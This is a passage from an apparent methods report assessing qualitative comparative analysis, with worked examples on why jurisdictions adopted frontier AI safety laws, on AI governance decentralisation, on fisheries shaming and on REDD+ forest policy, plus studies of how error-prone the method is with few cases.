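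He tests this argument on an invented world in which he knows the causes. A high national income and a high share of native residents each produce good education. Strong unions and left-wing parties have no effect on education, though a high share of native residents also strengthens the left-wing parties. When he gives QCA every kind of case that can occur in this world, the conservative solution and an intermediate solution both include unions and left-wing parties. The parsimonious solution contains only the two true causes.

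To reach the parsimonious solution, however, QCA has to assume outcomes for six empty rows, five of which are impossible in that world. Some of these impossible rows combine a high share of native residents with weak left-wing parties. Carsten Schneider and Claudius Wagemann, who wrote a standard textbook on set-theoretic methods, object to the parsimonious solution for this reason. Their best-known example of an untenable assumption is a pregnant man. They prefer solutions that exclude such assumptions. Baumgartner concedes that they have identified a serious problem, but he would replace the algorithm rather than accept a longer formula.

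Dușa defends the intermediate solution for a different reason. He wants QCA to find combinations that are "robustly sufficient", meaning that they guarantee the outcome when present. Someone who wants to produce an outcome may not mind if the combination includes an unnecessary condition, as long as it works. The drug-prevention study also used the intermediate solution, on the grounds that it was a good balance between simplicity and complexity.

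A condition makes a visible difference when two rows differ only in that condition and have different outcomes. The AI episodes contain one clean pair of this kind, because the row with SB 53 differs only in S from the row that holds SB 1047, Congress and China. There is no such pair for H or M, so the data contain no evidence that either helps a rule pass, but the conservative solution still includes them. If the three American states counted as one market, New York and Illinois would both have M, and the conservative solution would change to M × S, which requires a large market instead of a small one. The parsimonious solution would still be S.

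This supports Baumgartner's view of which conditions to treat as possible causes. It does not justify telling the British government that a developer's support would be enough, because no bill has been tried under those conditions. The clean pair is also weaker evidence than it looks, because SB 53 both had an endorsement that SB 1047 lacked and imposed milder duties. The truth table has no column for how strict a bill's duties are.

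### A simulation of the three solutions

In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, Baumgartner (2021) compared the solutions in a large simulation. He first had to make Dușa's goal achievable, because a handful of conditions can't guarantee an outcome in the real world. For example, a working power station with intact lines supplies a city with electricity, but not if the staff are on strike. Baumgartner therefore counted a combination as robustly sufficient if the outcome would always follow in ideal data, where nothing outside the model interferes. He called it minimal if removing any part would mean it was no longer robustly sufficient.

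He generated 1,000 random causal structures with five possible causes and one outcome. From each he produced a complete set of 32 cases, then removed 2, 9 or 16 of them to imitate empty rows and added random copies of the rest. He left some of the crisp data sets free of errors, and in others he replaced 5 or 15 per cent of the cases with ones that contradicted the true structure. He also made fuzzy versions, for a total of 15,000 data sets, and analysed them with several consistency thresholds.

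On average, 83 per cent of the conservative solution's combinations in the crisp data were robustly sufficient, compared with 63 per cent of the parsimonious solution's. Listing the truth table rows that passed the threshold did better still, at 88 per cent. This is not surprising, because a claim about a longer combination is more cautious.

The parsimonious solution was better at finding minimal combinations, meaning those with no superfluous conditions. In error-free crisp data, 75 per cent of its combinations were minimal, compared with about 60 per cent for the intermediate solution and 28 per cent for the conservative one. When the crisp data contained errors, its share fell to 20 per cent, and the other two solutions had even lower shares. In the hardest crisp test, with half the possible combinations missing and 15 per cent of cases wrong, the parsimonious solution's share was 7 per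 cent.

The intermediate solution did not rank first on either measure, even when Baumgartner gave it correct expectations about the direction of every cause's effect. This is strong evidence against the usual practice of preferring it, though he acknowledges that it might do better when errors are not random. Errors in coding AI laws are unlikely to be random, because a coder who misunderstands what counts as a developer's support will make the same mistake in several cases.

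The results for the eleven episodes may be unreliable. Three of the eight rows in the truth table are empty, 20 of the 44 scores are contested, and even the smallest data set in the simulation had 26 cases. The parsimonious formula S is therefore best read as a hypothesis to test within the cases.

### Coincidence analysis

Baumgartner's alternative algorithm is called coincidence analysis. QCA starts with complete rows and removes conditions, whereas coincidence analysis starts with single conditions and adds others only when necessary. Baumgartner and Ambühl explain in *Causal Modeling with Multi-Value and Fuzzy-Set Coincidence Analysis* that it can also find chains in which one outcome causes another, while QCA analyses one outcome at a time. For example, coincidence analysis could look for a model in which a milder bill wins a developer's support and that support helps the bill to pass.

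The algorithm first tests whether each condition, present or absent, is sufficient for the outcome by itself, and combines only those that fail. It then joins the sufficient conditions with "or" until together they cover enough of the outcome to count as necessary. This coverage requirement is stricter than usual QCA practice, which often sets no minimum. Baumgartner and Ambühl want a minimum because low coverage means that causes outside the model are affecting the outcome, and these may also be distorting the model's results.

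Applied by hand to the eleven episodes, with a threshold of 0.7 for both phases, coincidence analysis gives an unexpected answer. S passes the first phase with a consistency of 1. So does a small market, because three of the four episodes with one (South Korea, New York and Illinois, but not Canada) ended in a rule. No other condition or combination qualifies. S and a small market each cover three of the five adoptions, which is too few, but together they cover four. The result is

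adoption = m + S,

meaning that either a small market or a developer's support is enough. QCA rejected the first of these because it tests each row separately, and South Korea's row was contradictory. Coincidence analysis pooled that row with New York and Illinois, which adopted rules with a developer's support. If the threshold for sufficiency were 0.8, a small market would fail, S alone would cover too little, and the algorithm would return no model at all. For these data, no model may be the most honest answer.

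In *QCA extensions*, Dușa calls coincidence analysis a sub-variant of QCA rather than a separate method, and shows that his own software finds the same parsimonious formulas on an example data set. He explains in *Pseudo-counterfactual analysis* that current QCA software finds them without adding the empty rows, and concludes that coincidence analysis uses those rows implicitly. Baumgartner's complaint about impossible assumptions therefore applies to the older algorithm more than to current software. Still, anyone who reads "S is sufficient" as a prediction for new cases is making a claim about the empty rows, whichever program produced that result.

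### Newer measures of fit

Standard consistency can be high even for an irrelevant condition when most cases have the outcome, a problem that will grow as more jurisdictions adopt rules. If ten of twelve episodes ended in a law, a condition unrelated to adoption would still have an expected consistency of about 0.83. De Souter (2024), in *Evaluating Boolean relationships in Configurational Comparative Methods*, traced the problem to the measure ignoring cases with neither the condition nor the outcome, and proposed additional measures that use them.

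De Souter and Baumgartner, in *New sufficiency and necessity measures for model building with Coincidence Analysis* (2025), went further and replaced the standard measures. Their new measure of sufficiency gives more weight to counterexamples when the outcome is common and less when it is rare:

adjusted consistency = *a* / (*a* + (*Y*/*N*) × *b*).

Here *a* is the number of cases with both the condition and the outcome, *b* the number with the condition but not the outcome, and *Y* and *N* the total numbers of cases with and without the outcome. For an irrelevant condition, the expected value is always one half. The new measure of necessity works on the same principle:

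adjusted coverage = *d* / (*d* + (*N*/*Y*) × *c*),

where *d* is the number of cases with neither the condition nor the outcome, and *c* the number with the outcome but not the condition.

They tested several pairs of measures on crisp data from 1,000 artificial causal structures, varying the share of cases with the outcome from 10 to 90 per cent. This pair scored 0.57 for overall quality, compared with 0.46 for standard consistency and coverage. The gain came from data in which the outcome was very common or very rare. When about half the cases had the outcome, all the measures performed about equally well. The results do not apply to fuzzy data, for which the measures need a further correction.

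With the new measures, the adjusted coverage of S across the eleven episodes is 6/(6 + 1.2 × 2) = 0.71, so S now passes the 0.7 threshold by itself and the small market drops out of the model. The new model is more plausible, but S passes by only about 0.01. Also, five of the eleven episodes ended in adoption, and in that range the simulation gives no reason to prefer the new measures.

The new measures have a further disadvantage for comparing countries, which is that researchers have to be especially careful about which negative cases they include. In the earlier example of parliamentary hearings, adding forty countries with neither hearings nor a rule left standard consistency at 5/9, or 0.56. The adjusted measure rose from 0.56 to 0.92, because the counterexamples lose most of their weight once adoption looks rare.

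### Changing one score

SB 1047 scored 0 for a developer's support, but another coder could give it a 1 because of the favourable remarks from Elon Musk and Anthropic. If only that one of the 44 scores changes, SB 1047 moves into the same row as SB 53. The two California bills had opposite outcomes, so that row's consistency falls from 1 to 0.5.

Only the row with New York and Illinois still leads to adoption. The conservative solution becomes h × m × S, which means a developer's support is sufficient for adoption where no developer is based and the market is small. It covers two of the five adoptions, down from three.

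The parsimonious solution can no longer be S, because S would include the contradictory California row. Two equally short solutions replace it. Combining the New York and Illinois row with one empty row gives h × S (support where no frontier developer is based), and combining it with a different empty row gives m × S (support where the market is small). Both have a consistency of 1 and a coverage of 0.4, and the table gives no basis for choosing between them.

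The first answer predicts that Britain would adopt a rule if a leading developer backed the bill. The second makes no prediction for Britain, because its market is large. A researcher could try to resolve the California contradiction by adding a condition for how heavy the bill's duties were, which is the most obvious difference between SB 1047 and SB 53. The truth table would then have sixteen rows and only eleven episodes to fill them.

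## What comparative studies of AI policy and older regulation have found

Several researchers have used QCA to compare how governments handle AI. The closest study to this report's subject is by Sun and Chen, whose calibration thresholds were discussed above, but neither it nor the three others described below has frontier AI safety rules as its outcome. Some older policy fields have been studied long enough to show whether such findings last. In forest policy, for example, one research group scored nearly the same countries three times in four years.

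### Eight countries and three conditions

Sun and Chen studied why some countries govern AI from the centre while others spread power among local governments, companies and research institutions. Their outcome is membership in the set of countries with decentralised AI governance. They measured this with counts of national AI strategies and laws, local AI policies, and open models, datasets and developer communities, plus a published score for the involvement of non-state actors. Their three conditions are income per head, AI research capacity and the level of ethical risk.

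For research capacity, they set full membership at 0.794, the crossover at 0.099 and full non-membership at 0.017. For ethical risk, they set the same three thresholds at 0.564, 0.093 and 0.030. For income, they fitted a curve to the World Bank's income classes.

| Country | High income | Strong research | High ethical risk | Decentralised governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
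| United States | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Germany | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| France | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Brazil | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| India | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Singapore | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Russia | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The main result is that high income and strong research capacity were together sufficient for decentralisation (consistency 0.861, coverage 0.774). Two combinations were sufficient for centralisation: high income with weak research capacity (consistency 0.859, coverage 0.744), and weak research capacity with high ethical risk (consistency 0.898, coverage 0.476). High income was the only condition found to be necessary for decentralisation (consistency 0.964).

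The finding that high income is necessary for decentralisation is weak. Seven of the eight countries score above 0.5 on income, so high income looks nearly necessary for any outcome. Its consistency as a necessary condition for centralisation, the opposite outcome, is 0.848, which is below the usual threshold of 0.9 only because of India, the one country with a low income score. The finding also depends on counting China as a high-income country. China's income per head was $13,390, and the World Bank's high-income class begins above $14,005. By the World Bank's definition, China, the most decentralised country in the sample, would lack the condition that is supposed to be necessary for decentralisation.

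Income adds nothing to the sufficient combination either. A country's score for a combination is its lowest score on any of the conditions in it, and in all eight countries the research score is lower than the income score. Strong research capacity alone therefore has the same consistency and coverage as the two conditions together. Sun and Chen report both versions and call research capacity the core condition.

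### Singapore and the consistency threshold

Four countries score above 0.5 on both income and research. The United States and China also score high on ethical risk, so they share one row of the truth table, while Germany and Singapore score low on it and share another. Germany's governance is fairly decentralised (0.69) and Singapore's is not (0.18), so their row would be contradictory if the scores were crisp (0 or 1).

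With fuzzy scores, the row's consistency is 0.82, above Sun and Chen's threshold of 0.80. They also required a PRI of at least 0.65, to exclude rows that fit the outcome and its absence about equally well. Recalculating the row from their published measurements gives a PRI of 0.644. If that figure is right, the row narrowly fails their test, and the main result should not include it.

Only the row with the United States and China would be left. The paper reports this result in a robustness test that raised the consistency threshold to 0.85. The sufficient combination then became high income, strong research *and* high ethical risk, with a consistency of 0.948 and a coverage of 0.532. The paper acknowledges that the original combination is not robust, but maintains that income and research are important determinants. The change matters most for ethical risk. At the lower threshold, the paper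 concludes that ethical risk has little to do with decentralisation, but at the higher one it is part of the only combination that leads to decentralisation.

Singapore's research capacity score of 0.120 is also only just above the crossover of 0.099. Germany's score is 0.133. A crossover of 0.125 would have moved Singapore to the row with France and Russia and left Germany alone in a consistent row.

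Sun and Chen attribute Singapore's departure from the pattern to its tradition of central development planning and its wish to balance innovation with the public interest. They treat France as the other exception, because it has a high income and weak research but is not especially centralised, and they cite its public consultations and support for smaller companies. They conclude that countries which give more weight to ethical risk choose a more balanced approach, and they recommend that approach to others. But Singapore and France have the two lowest scores for ethical risk in the sample. The study doesn't separately measure how much countries worry about ethical risk, which could be a lot even where the risk is small. The recommendation is based on the case descriptions, which Sun and Chen wrote after seeing which countries didn't fit.

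### Why China scores as the most decentralised country

Many readers will find China's score of 0.97 surprising. Sun and Chen defend it by pointing out that China has long tested economic policies locally and now does the same with AI. Shanghai, for example, enacted the first provincial AI regulation in 2022, and Beijing and Shenzhen have their own plans. They also cite the State Council's principle that the market should play the dominant role in setting the direction of AI development.

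Counting policy documents can't show who decided their content. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, collected 580 provincial AI policies from 2017 to 2022 and studied how provinces took up the national AI plan of 2017. Provinces were under pressure to follow the plan, and the researchers suspect that some simply copied it to show loyalty. Such copying would raise the number of local policies and so make China look more decentralised.

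They also found differences between the centre and the provinces. The national plan mentions national security eight times, while the provincial plans mention it four times in total and focus on local growth. The provinces' 2020 targets for the core AI industry added up to 432 billion yuan, almost three times the national target. Sun and Chen are probably right that Chinese provinces have some freedom in promoting AI, but this doesn't show that they have the same freedom to restrict it.

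Another problem is that a large country with many provinces and a large AI industry will tend to produce more local policies and more open models, whereas Singapore, a city-state, has no provinces. The measure of research capacity also favours large countries, because its indicators include the numbers of articles, patents, AI systems and supercomputers. Strong research and decentralisation may therefore match partly because both measures reflect the size of the AI sector.

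The outcome also doesn't measure frontier AI safety rules. Germany and France have different scores even though both are subject to the EU's AI Act. The document counts stop in December 2024, before any American state had enacted a frontier AI safety law.

### Three other studies of AI policy

Khanal and colleagues studied whether, how fast and how widely each province adopted the national plan. They used four conditions: the strength of private AI companies, the strength of universities, income per head and the province's political weight in Beijing. Of the 30 provinces in their data, 24 had a long-term plan, and none of the four conditions was necessary for having one.

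The study found one combination sufficient for speed, a strong private sector and high political authority with weaker universities. This combination covers Anhui, Fujian, Guangdong and Shandong. Its consistency of 0.856 passes the usual threshold, even though one of the four cases it is meant to explain has the opposite outcome. By the study's own figures, Anhui took 623 days to produce a plan, longer than 17 of the 24 provinces that have one.

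Two other provinces did not fit the explanations. Guangxi is poor, with weak companies and universities and little political influence, yet it adopted its plan in 251 days and used every type of policy instrument in the study. Khanal and colleagues credit its leaders, who were keen on digital technology and hoped to use AI to build ties with Southeast Asia. Beijing scored high on all four conditions but took 2,123 days to adopt its plan. Studies of American AI laws could have the same problem as the Guangxi case, because a table of structural conditions leaves out causes like Senator Wiener's persistence in California.

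*Are We Ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (Gürsoy, 2025) covers 174 countries but addresses a different question from this report's. Its outcome is the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, and its conditions are the index's four components: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. All four were necessary for a high score, with consistencies between 0.925 and 0.958.

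This result was almost guaranteed because the index is the sum of the four components, so a country needs high scores on most of them to reach a high total. The components also tend to go together, with 58 countries high on all four and 52 low on all four. Gürsoy treats the result as confirming four hypotheses about what makes countries ready for AI, but it mostly reflects how the IMF built the index, and a larger sample would not change that.

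The political scientist Fernando Filgueiras compared 30 developing countries to see how political institutions affect the results of AI policy, and found that authoritarian countries did better at developing AI. This comparison is more informative because the definition of AI development doesn't include a country's regime. But a government can be good at building an AI industry without placing any safety duties on it, so we can't infer from this finding which governments will adopt such duties.

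### Ten attempts to shame fishing nations

Researchers have argued for years over a small QCA data set from Stokke's study of ten attempts to shame countries into better fishing practices. The attempts involved cod in the Barents Sea and the Northwest Atlantic and krill in the Southern Ocean, and five of them succeeded. Cooper and Glaesser (2016) reproduce the data and follow the argument in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*.

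Stokke's five conditions are whether scientific advice supported the criticism (A), whether the target had broken an explicit commitment (C), whether it needed future deals under the same regime (S), whether changing its behaviour would be inconvenient (I) and whether it faced political costs at home for refusing (R). Five conditions make 32 rows, and the ten cases fill eight of them. The three solutions are

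conservative: success = A × S × I × R + A × C × S × i × r + A × c × s × i × r

intermediate: success = A × i + A × S × R

parsimonious: success = i + S × R.

The solutions differ on whether critics need scientific support. Under the parsimonious solution, critics can succeed without it if the change they want is convenient. The other two solutions include scientific advice in every route. All five successes had such advice, but only two of the ten attempts lacked it. Those two are in the same row, where the change was also inconvenient and none of the other conditions was present, so they had little chance even with scientific advice.

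Schneider and Wagemann proposed that researchers treat a condition as necessary if it was present in every success, and never assume success for an unobserved combination of conditions that lacks it. This rules out the parsimonious solution and leads to the intermediate one.

Cooper and Glaesser object that the same rule also applies to failures. Inconvenience was present in every failure. If it is necessary for failure, a convenient change must always succeed, even without scientific advice. The two conclusions conflict for all eight combinations in which the change is convenient and the advice is missing. None of the eight was observed, and both conclusions can hold only if all eight are impossible. Nothing about fishing suggests that they are, since a critic could easily ask for a convenient change that no scientific body had recommended.

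This good objection shows why the dispute has lasted. The successive analyses all used the same ten cases, so they could not test whether Stokke's findings held for new ones. Adding one or two attempts to obtain a convenient change without scientific support would have been more useful than another rule for handling combinations of conditions that had no cases.

### Forest policy in three rounds

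Research on REDD+, an international scheme that rewards developing countries for protecting their forests, comes much closer to a real test. In *Enabling factors for establishing REDD+ in a context of weak governance*, Korhonen-Kurki, Sehring and colleagues (2013) scored twelve countries on data from 2012 to find out why only some had adopted comprehensive policies under the scheme. They counted a country as successful if it had at least two of five elements, such as a national strategy, a coordinating body or a system for measuring emissions. Only Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam met that standard.

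Six conditions would have produced 64 possible combinations for only twelve countries, so the researchers worked in two steps. They first compared three institutional conditions: pressure on forests, effective forest law and policy change already under way. They then took the countries with favourable institutions and added three conditions about political actors: national ownership (leadership by the country's own institutions rather than foreign donors), coalitions pushing for change, and broad consultation.

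In a comparative study of forest policy, researchers concluded that to succeed, a country needed prior policy change, along with either pressure on its forests or effective forest law. National ownership and coalitions were also necessary, and in the right institutional setting they were sufficient. Consultation played only a minor role. The scores drew on two years of work by almost 50 country experts, but the researchers warned that three successes were too few to generalise much from.

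Brockhaus, Korhonen-Kurki and colleagues (2016), in *REDD+, transformational change and the promise of performance-based payments*, repeated the exercise with data from 2014. Bolivia dropped out, and Ethiopia and Guyana joined. The definition of success stayed the same, which makes this the cleanest comparison. This time six countries succeeded, and three of them lacked at least one condition identified as necessary in the first round. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Vietnam had no national ownership, and Tanzania had neither ownership nor prior policy change. Mozambique had gained the policy change it lacked in 2012 and now met all the conditions in the first round's conclusion, but it still failed.

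Eleven countries were in both rounds. The first round's conclusion, applied to these countries' 2014 scores on the conditions, correctly predicts whether they succeeded in 2014 in seven cases. A stricter reading of the first round, in which Indonesia's route works only without broad consultation, is right in eight. Assuming that every country would have the same outcome as in 2012 is right in nine.

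*What drives policy change for REDD+?* (Korhonen-Kurki, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2018) reported the third round, which used data from 2016. This time, to succeed, a country had to have its policies in operation, with at least three of five indicators present, and a coalition counted only if it included powerful actors. Six countries succeeded again, with Peru replacing Vietnam. The table below uses the published scores.

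| Data from | Successes | Successes with prior policy change | Failures with prior policy change | Successes with national ownership | Successes with coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 of 12 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2014 | 6 of 13 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| 2016 | 6 of 13 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 (stricter definition) |

By 2016, prior policy change was a weak predictor of whether a country would succeed, although it looks like the finding that lasted and the researchers stressed its importance in both later rounds. It was still present in five of the six successes, but the share of failures that had it rose from a third to more than two thirds. The third article correctly gives this condition a coverage of 0.83. Its consistency as a sufficient condition is only 0.5, because only five of the ten countries that had it succeeded.

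The other institutional route in the third round combines pressure on forests with weak forest law. The article's examples are Indonesia and Tanzania. Ethiopia has the same scores on both conditions in the article's data table but did not succeed. The truth table puts Ethiopia in a different row, apparently by mistake, which makes this route look more consistent than it is.

The findings on donor money changed in a similar way. In 2014 Brockhaus and colleagues added a condition for whether a donor had formally promised to pay for results. Three countries had such a promise along with prior policy change and national ownership, and all three succeeded. Two years later four countries had all three conditions, but only Brazil and Peru succeeded. Korhonen-Kurki and colleagues explain the lack of success in Ethiopia and Mozambique by noting that both had received their promises only recently.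 This is plausible, and it suggests that the condition should have recorded how long a promise had been in place.

Some of the instability comes from the measurements. Tanzania counted as a success in 2014 because it had published a national strategy, though Brockhaus and colleagues describe that strategy as weak. The tighter definition of coalitions also produced an odd result. Coalitions were necessary for success in 2012, but by 2016 one route to success required the absence of powerful coalitions. This result does not justify advising a government to break up its reform coalition.

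The two later rounds supported the first round's claim about what was sufficient more than its claims about what was necessary. The full combination of favourable institutions, ownership and coalitions appeared six times in those rounds, and every case except Mozambique in 2014 succeeded. Peru is the best evidence for the claim. In 2012 it had everything except pressure on its forests or effective forest law. By 2016 the experts judged its forest law effective, and it succeeded. Of the other four successes, two were Brazil and Indonesia, which had helped to produce the finding, and two were Guyana in successive rounds. National ownership did not prove necessary, since it was missing from half of the twelve later successes.

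The difference makes sense, because a necessary condition fails as soon as one country reaches the outcome without it, and more countries do so as a policy spreads. The previous section's formula for frontier AI safety rules, in which a leading developer's support is sufficient, also rests on three successes. If Britain or Australia legislated without such support, the formula would still hold but would explain a smaller share of adoptions. A bill that failed despite a leading developer's support would count against the formula.

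## How often qualitative comparative analysis errs with few cases

The forest researchers could check their first result against two later rounds of data. Most QCA users have only one set of cases, so they need another way to judge how likely their formula is to be wrong. The worry about such errors is much older than QCA. Critics have tested for them by altering scores in real data sets to see whether the formula changes, and by generating data from known causes to see whether QCA finds them.

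### Mill's objection

QCA builds on two methods that John Stuart Mill described in 1843. The method of difference compares two cases that are alike in everything except one condition. If their outcomes differ, that condition caused the difference. The method of agreement compares several cases with the same outcome to find the only condition they share.

In *A System of Logic* (1843), Mill thought that neither method would work for nations. His example was whether restricting trade makes a country rich. A proof by difference would need two nations with the same resources, people, habits and laws, except that one had a more protective tariff. Mill called it "manifestly absurd" to expect such a pair. He thought the pair was impossible even in principle, because laws have causes, and two nations that were the same in everything else would also have the same tariff.

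California's SB 1047 and SB 53 are the closest AI regulation has come to such a pair, since they had the same author and went to the same governor. Mill's argument still applies, because whatever led Senator Wiener to write a milder bill and Anthropic to endorse it may also have changed Governor Newsom's mind.

The method of agreement fails for a different reason. If wealth has many causes, two rich nations that share only a tariff may be rich for different reasons. QCA partly avoids this problem by allowing several routes to the same outcome. Hug (2013), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, accepts this solution, but only when researchers derive the possible routes from theory before they look at the data. He found that many instead drew their theory from the software's results.

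The sociologist Stanley Lieberson argued in 1991 that a handful of cases can't establish that a condition makes an outcome somewhat more likely, so researchers with few cases tend to claim that it always or never leads to the outcome. One exception refutes such a claim, even if the exception is a coding mistake or a fluke. Sekhon explains in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) that imperfect measurement would sometimes make a cause that never failed appear to fail, and researchers would then wrongly discard it.

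Sekhon's example is Theda Skocpol's claim that foreign threats helped cause the great social revolutions. Barbara Geddes tested the claim on more countries and found that it did not hold. Sekhon replies that Geddes's evidence refutes only the claim that a threat is necessary or sufficient for revolution. The same data support the weaker claim that a threat makes revolution more likely.

Lowering the consistency threshold from 1 to 0.75 makes no difference in the table of eleven AI episodes. A lower threshold should help by letting a row contain some exceptions, but 0.75 tolerates one exception only in a row of at least four episodes. No row has more than three, so one exception still disqualifies a row.

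Seawright (2005), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis vis-à-vis Regression*, objects that the researcher has to give such a row a single outcome and in effect disregard some of its cases. This happened to South Korea's law. Seawright concludes that QCA needs assumptions at least as restrictive as those of regression, although advocates of QCA often recommend it for needing fewer.

### One wrong score among sixteen countries

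Hug tested how much one mistake matters. He took a data set on sixteen rich democracies that Ragin and others had used to explain why some have strong welfare states. It has four conditions: strong left-wing parties, strong unions, a corporatist industrial system and a socially homogeneous population. QCA gives the formula

strong welfare state = unions × corporatism × (left parties + homogeneity).

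Hug first removed each country in turn. The formula stayed the same in 14 of 16 runs. It changed when he removed Ireland, the only country with a strong welfare state but no strong left-wing parties, and when he removed Belgium, the only one with a strong welfare state but no homogeneous population. He then removed each possible pair of countries in turn, and the formula stayed the same in 91 of 120 runs.

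He then restored the countries and reversed one outcome score at a time. This changed the formula in four of 16 runs, those for Ireland, Belgium, Japan and New Zealand. Each of these countries is alone in its row of the truth table.

Hug reports that two wrong scores changed the formula in more than 60 per cent of runs. His table suggests that this is too low, because it lists the original formula in only 21 of 120 runs, which would mean that 82 per cent changed. A rule that disqualifies a row for a single exception would produce that higher figure. Thiem, Spöhel and Duşa, in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016), repeated the count with a consistency threshold of 0.75 and found that 64 of the 120 pairs, or 53 per cent, changed the formula. Most of the difference comes from the row shared by Austria and the four Nordic countries, which still meets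 the 0.75 threshold when one of its five scores is wrong.

Lowering the threshold further does not always help. Thiem and his co-authors found that the formula was less stable at thresholds between about 0.61 and 0.66 than at 0.75. In that range, two errors are enough to add the row for Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland to the formula, and two errors among the Nordic countries and Austria are still enough to remove the row for those countries.

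They also objected to fixing the number of errors in advance, since a researcher rarely knows that exactly two scores are wrong. If each outcome score instead has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the formula has a 58 per cent chance of surviving at thresholds just above 0.75. That error rate is not especially high. Hug cites a survey in which about 10 per cent of respondents misreported whether they had changed jobs, and he estimated error rates of up to 20 per cent for data on civil war and protest.

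Thiem and colleagues noticed that Hug had accidentally entered the wrong outcomes for Germany and the Netherlands in his own article. The mistake happens to make no difference at a threshold of 0.75, because the two countries share their row with Switzerland and two successes out of three fall below that threshold.

Michael Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem have a good reply to tests like Hug's. Critics had counted any formula that differed from the original as a failure, even if it was merely incomplete rather than false. If a coder gets Ireland wrong, QCA misses the route through homogeneity but still correctly finds the one through left-wing parties. An error in coding Japan, however, makes QCA add a false route, in which a homogeneous population produces a strong welfare state without unions, corporatism or left-wing parties.

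By that standard, only two of Hug's sixteen single errors, those for Japan and New Zealand, produce a false claim. The reply is even stronger for missing countries, since removing a pair changed the formula in 29 instances, and in 28 of them the new formula was correct but incomplete. Leaving out a case is therefore much less harmful than scoring it wrongly, which is a reason to drop an episode that nobody can code with confidence.

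### Arel-Bundock's double bind

Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, designed his simulation with this reply in mind. He used the same invented causal law, with four conditions and one outcome, that Baumgartner and Thiem had used in their defence of QCA. He generated hundreds of thousands of data sets, each with 20 to 300 cases, of which zero to three were wrong. He then broke each formula that QCA produced into the separate causal claims it implied and counted how many were false. He did not count it as an error when a formula left out part of the law.

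When one of 50 cases was wrong, about 30 per cent of the claims were false. With three wrong cases, about 60 per cent were false. More data did not solve the problem if the researcher kept the strictest consistency threshold, 1. Even with 300 cases, a single wrong case made 38 per cent of the claims false.

A threshold of 0.75 helped considerably in large data sets, reducing the share of false claims to about 20 per cent in a set of about 50 cases with one error. With 20 correct cases and one wrong one, the share was still about 30 per cent.

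QCA needed more than 70 cases to recover the whole law, even when every combination of conditions was equally common. When some combinations were more common than others, as they usually are in politics, it typically needed more than 300. Researchers with few cases will therefore miss part of the truth, but those who collect hundreds will know each case less well and make more coding mistakes, which lead QCA to false claims. Half of the 199 published studies Arel-Bundock examined had fewer than 63 cases.

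His design fully meets the objection about incomplete formulas. It also favors QCA in its scoring. When QCA returned several formulas that fit equally well, he scored only the best one, although a real researcher would not know which one that was. The design is weaker in that he used a single causal law, placed the errors at random, and did not let simulated researchers go back and check suspicious cases.

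The eleven AI episodes are fewer than the cases in any of his data sets. *QCA for field research* (2025) describes QCA as most useful with 10 to 50 cases and warns that smaller studies require changes to the method. The eleven episodes are just inside that range, and Sun and Chen's eight countries are below it. Using three conditions instead of four helps somewhat, but 30 per cent probably understates the share of false claims that one wrong score would produce here.

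### Patterns that arise by chance

Even without coding errors, a formula may fit a small data set by luck. In *Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Braumoeller (2015) adapted the permutation test, a standard statistical tool, to measure this risk. The test keeps each case's scores on the conditions but shuffles the outcomes among the cases. If the shuffled data often fit the formula as well as the real data do, the fit is weak evidence. Braumoeller also corrected for the number of combinations that QCA examines, since searching through more of them makes an accidental fit more likely. He applied the test to a study of why protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring and concluded that even very strong QCA results could plausibly be due to chance.

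With few cases, one can count by hand how often a pattern would arise by chance. In Sun and Chen's study of eight countries, four have strong research capacity and four have decentralised AI governance. Three (China, the United States and Germany) have both. There are 70 ways to choose which four countries are decentralised. One includes all four countries with strong research capacity, and 4 × 4 = 16 include exactly three of them. If research capacity and decentralisation were unrelated, three or more countries would still have both in 17 of the 70 arrangements, or 24 per cent.

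That calculation assumes that research capacity was the only condition of interest. But ethical risk is also high in four of the countries, and Sun and Chen could have reported a match with the presence or absence of either condition. At least one such match of three or more countries occurs in 52 of the 70 arrangements, or 74 per cent. These figures use only whether each country's scores are above or below 0.5. A permutation test on the fuzzy scores, which contain more information, might give a different answer. Braumoeller's software can run such a test, as well as a simpler one for crisp data, according to RDocumentation's *QCAfalsePositive* (2015).

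The evidence from the AI episodes is a little stronger. Five of the eleven ended in a rule, including all three that had a leading developer's support. There are 165 ways to pick three episodes out of eleven, and in ten of them all three ended in a rule. If support is irrelevant, the chance that all three supported episodes would end in a rule is therefore 6 per cent.

QCA would have been just as ready to report another combination, however. Apart from the group with support, the episodes contain three other small groups that could have had a perfect record:

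- the four with a small market (South Korea, New York, Illinois and Canada)
- the three with a large market but no resident developer (the EU, Japan and Britain)
- the three with a resident developer but no support (SB 1047, Congress and China).

There are 462 ways to distribute five adoptions among eleven episodes. In 90 of these, or 19 per cent, at least one of the four groups consists entirely of adopters. The true risk of finding such a group by chance is higher, because there are 56 ways to choose three conditions from the eight candidates, and because the three American states did not legislate independently.

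A test on so few cases can also miss a real cause. Suppose a developer's support always led to a law. With support in only three of eleven episodes and adoption in five, chance alone would produce a perfect record 6 per cent of the time, so support could not pass the usual 5 per cent test. Passing would require a perfect record in four episodes, which chance would produce 1.5 per cent of the time. Failing the test is therefore no evidence that support doesn't matter.

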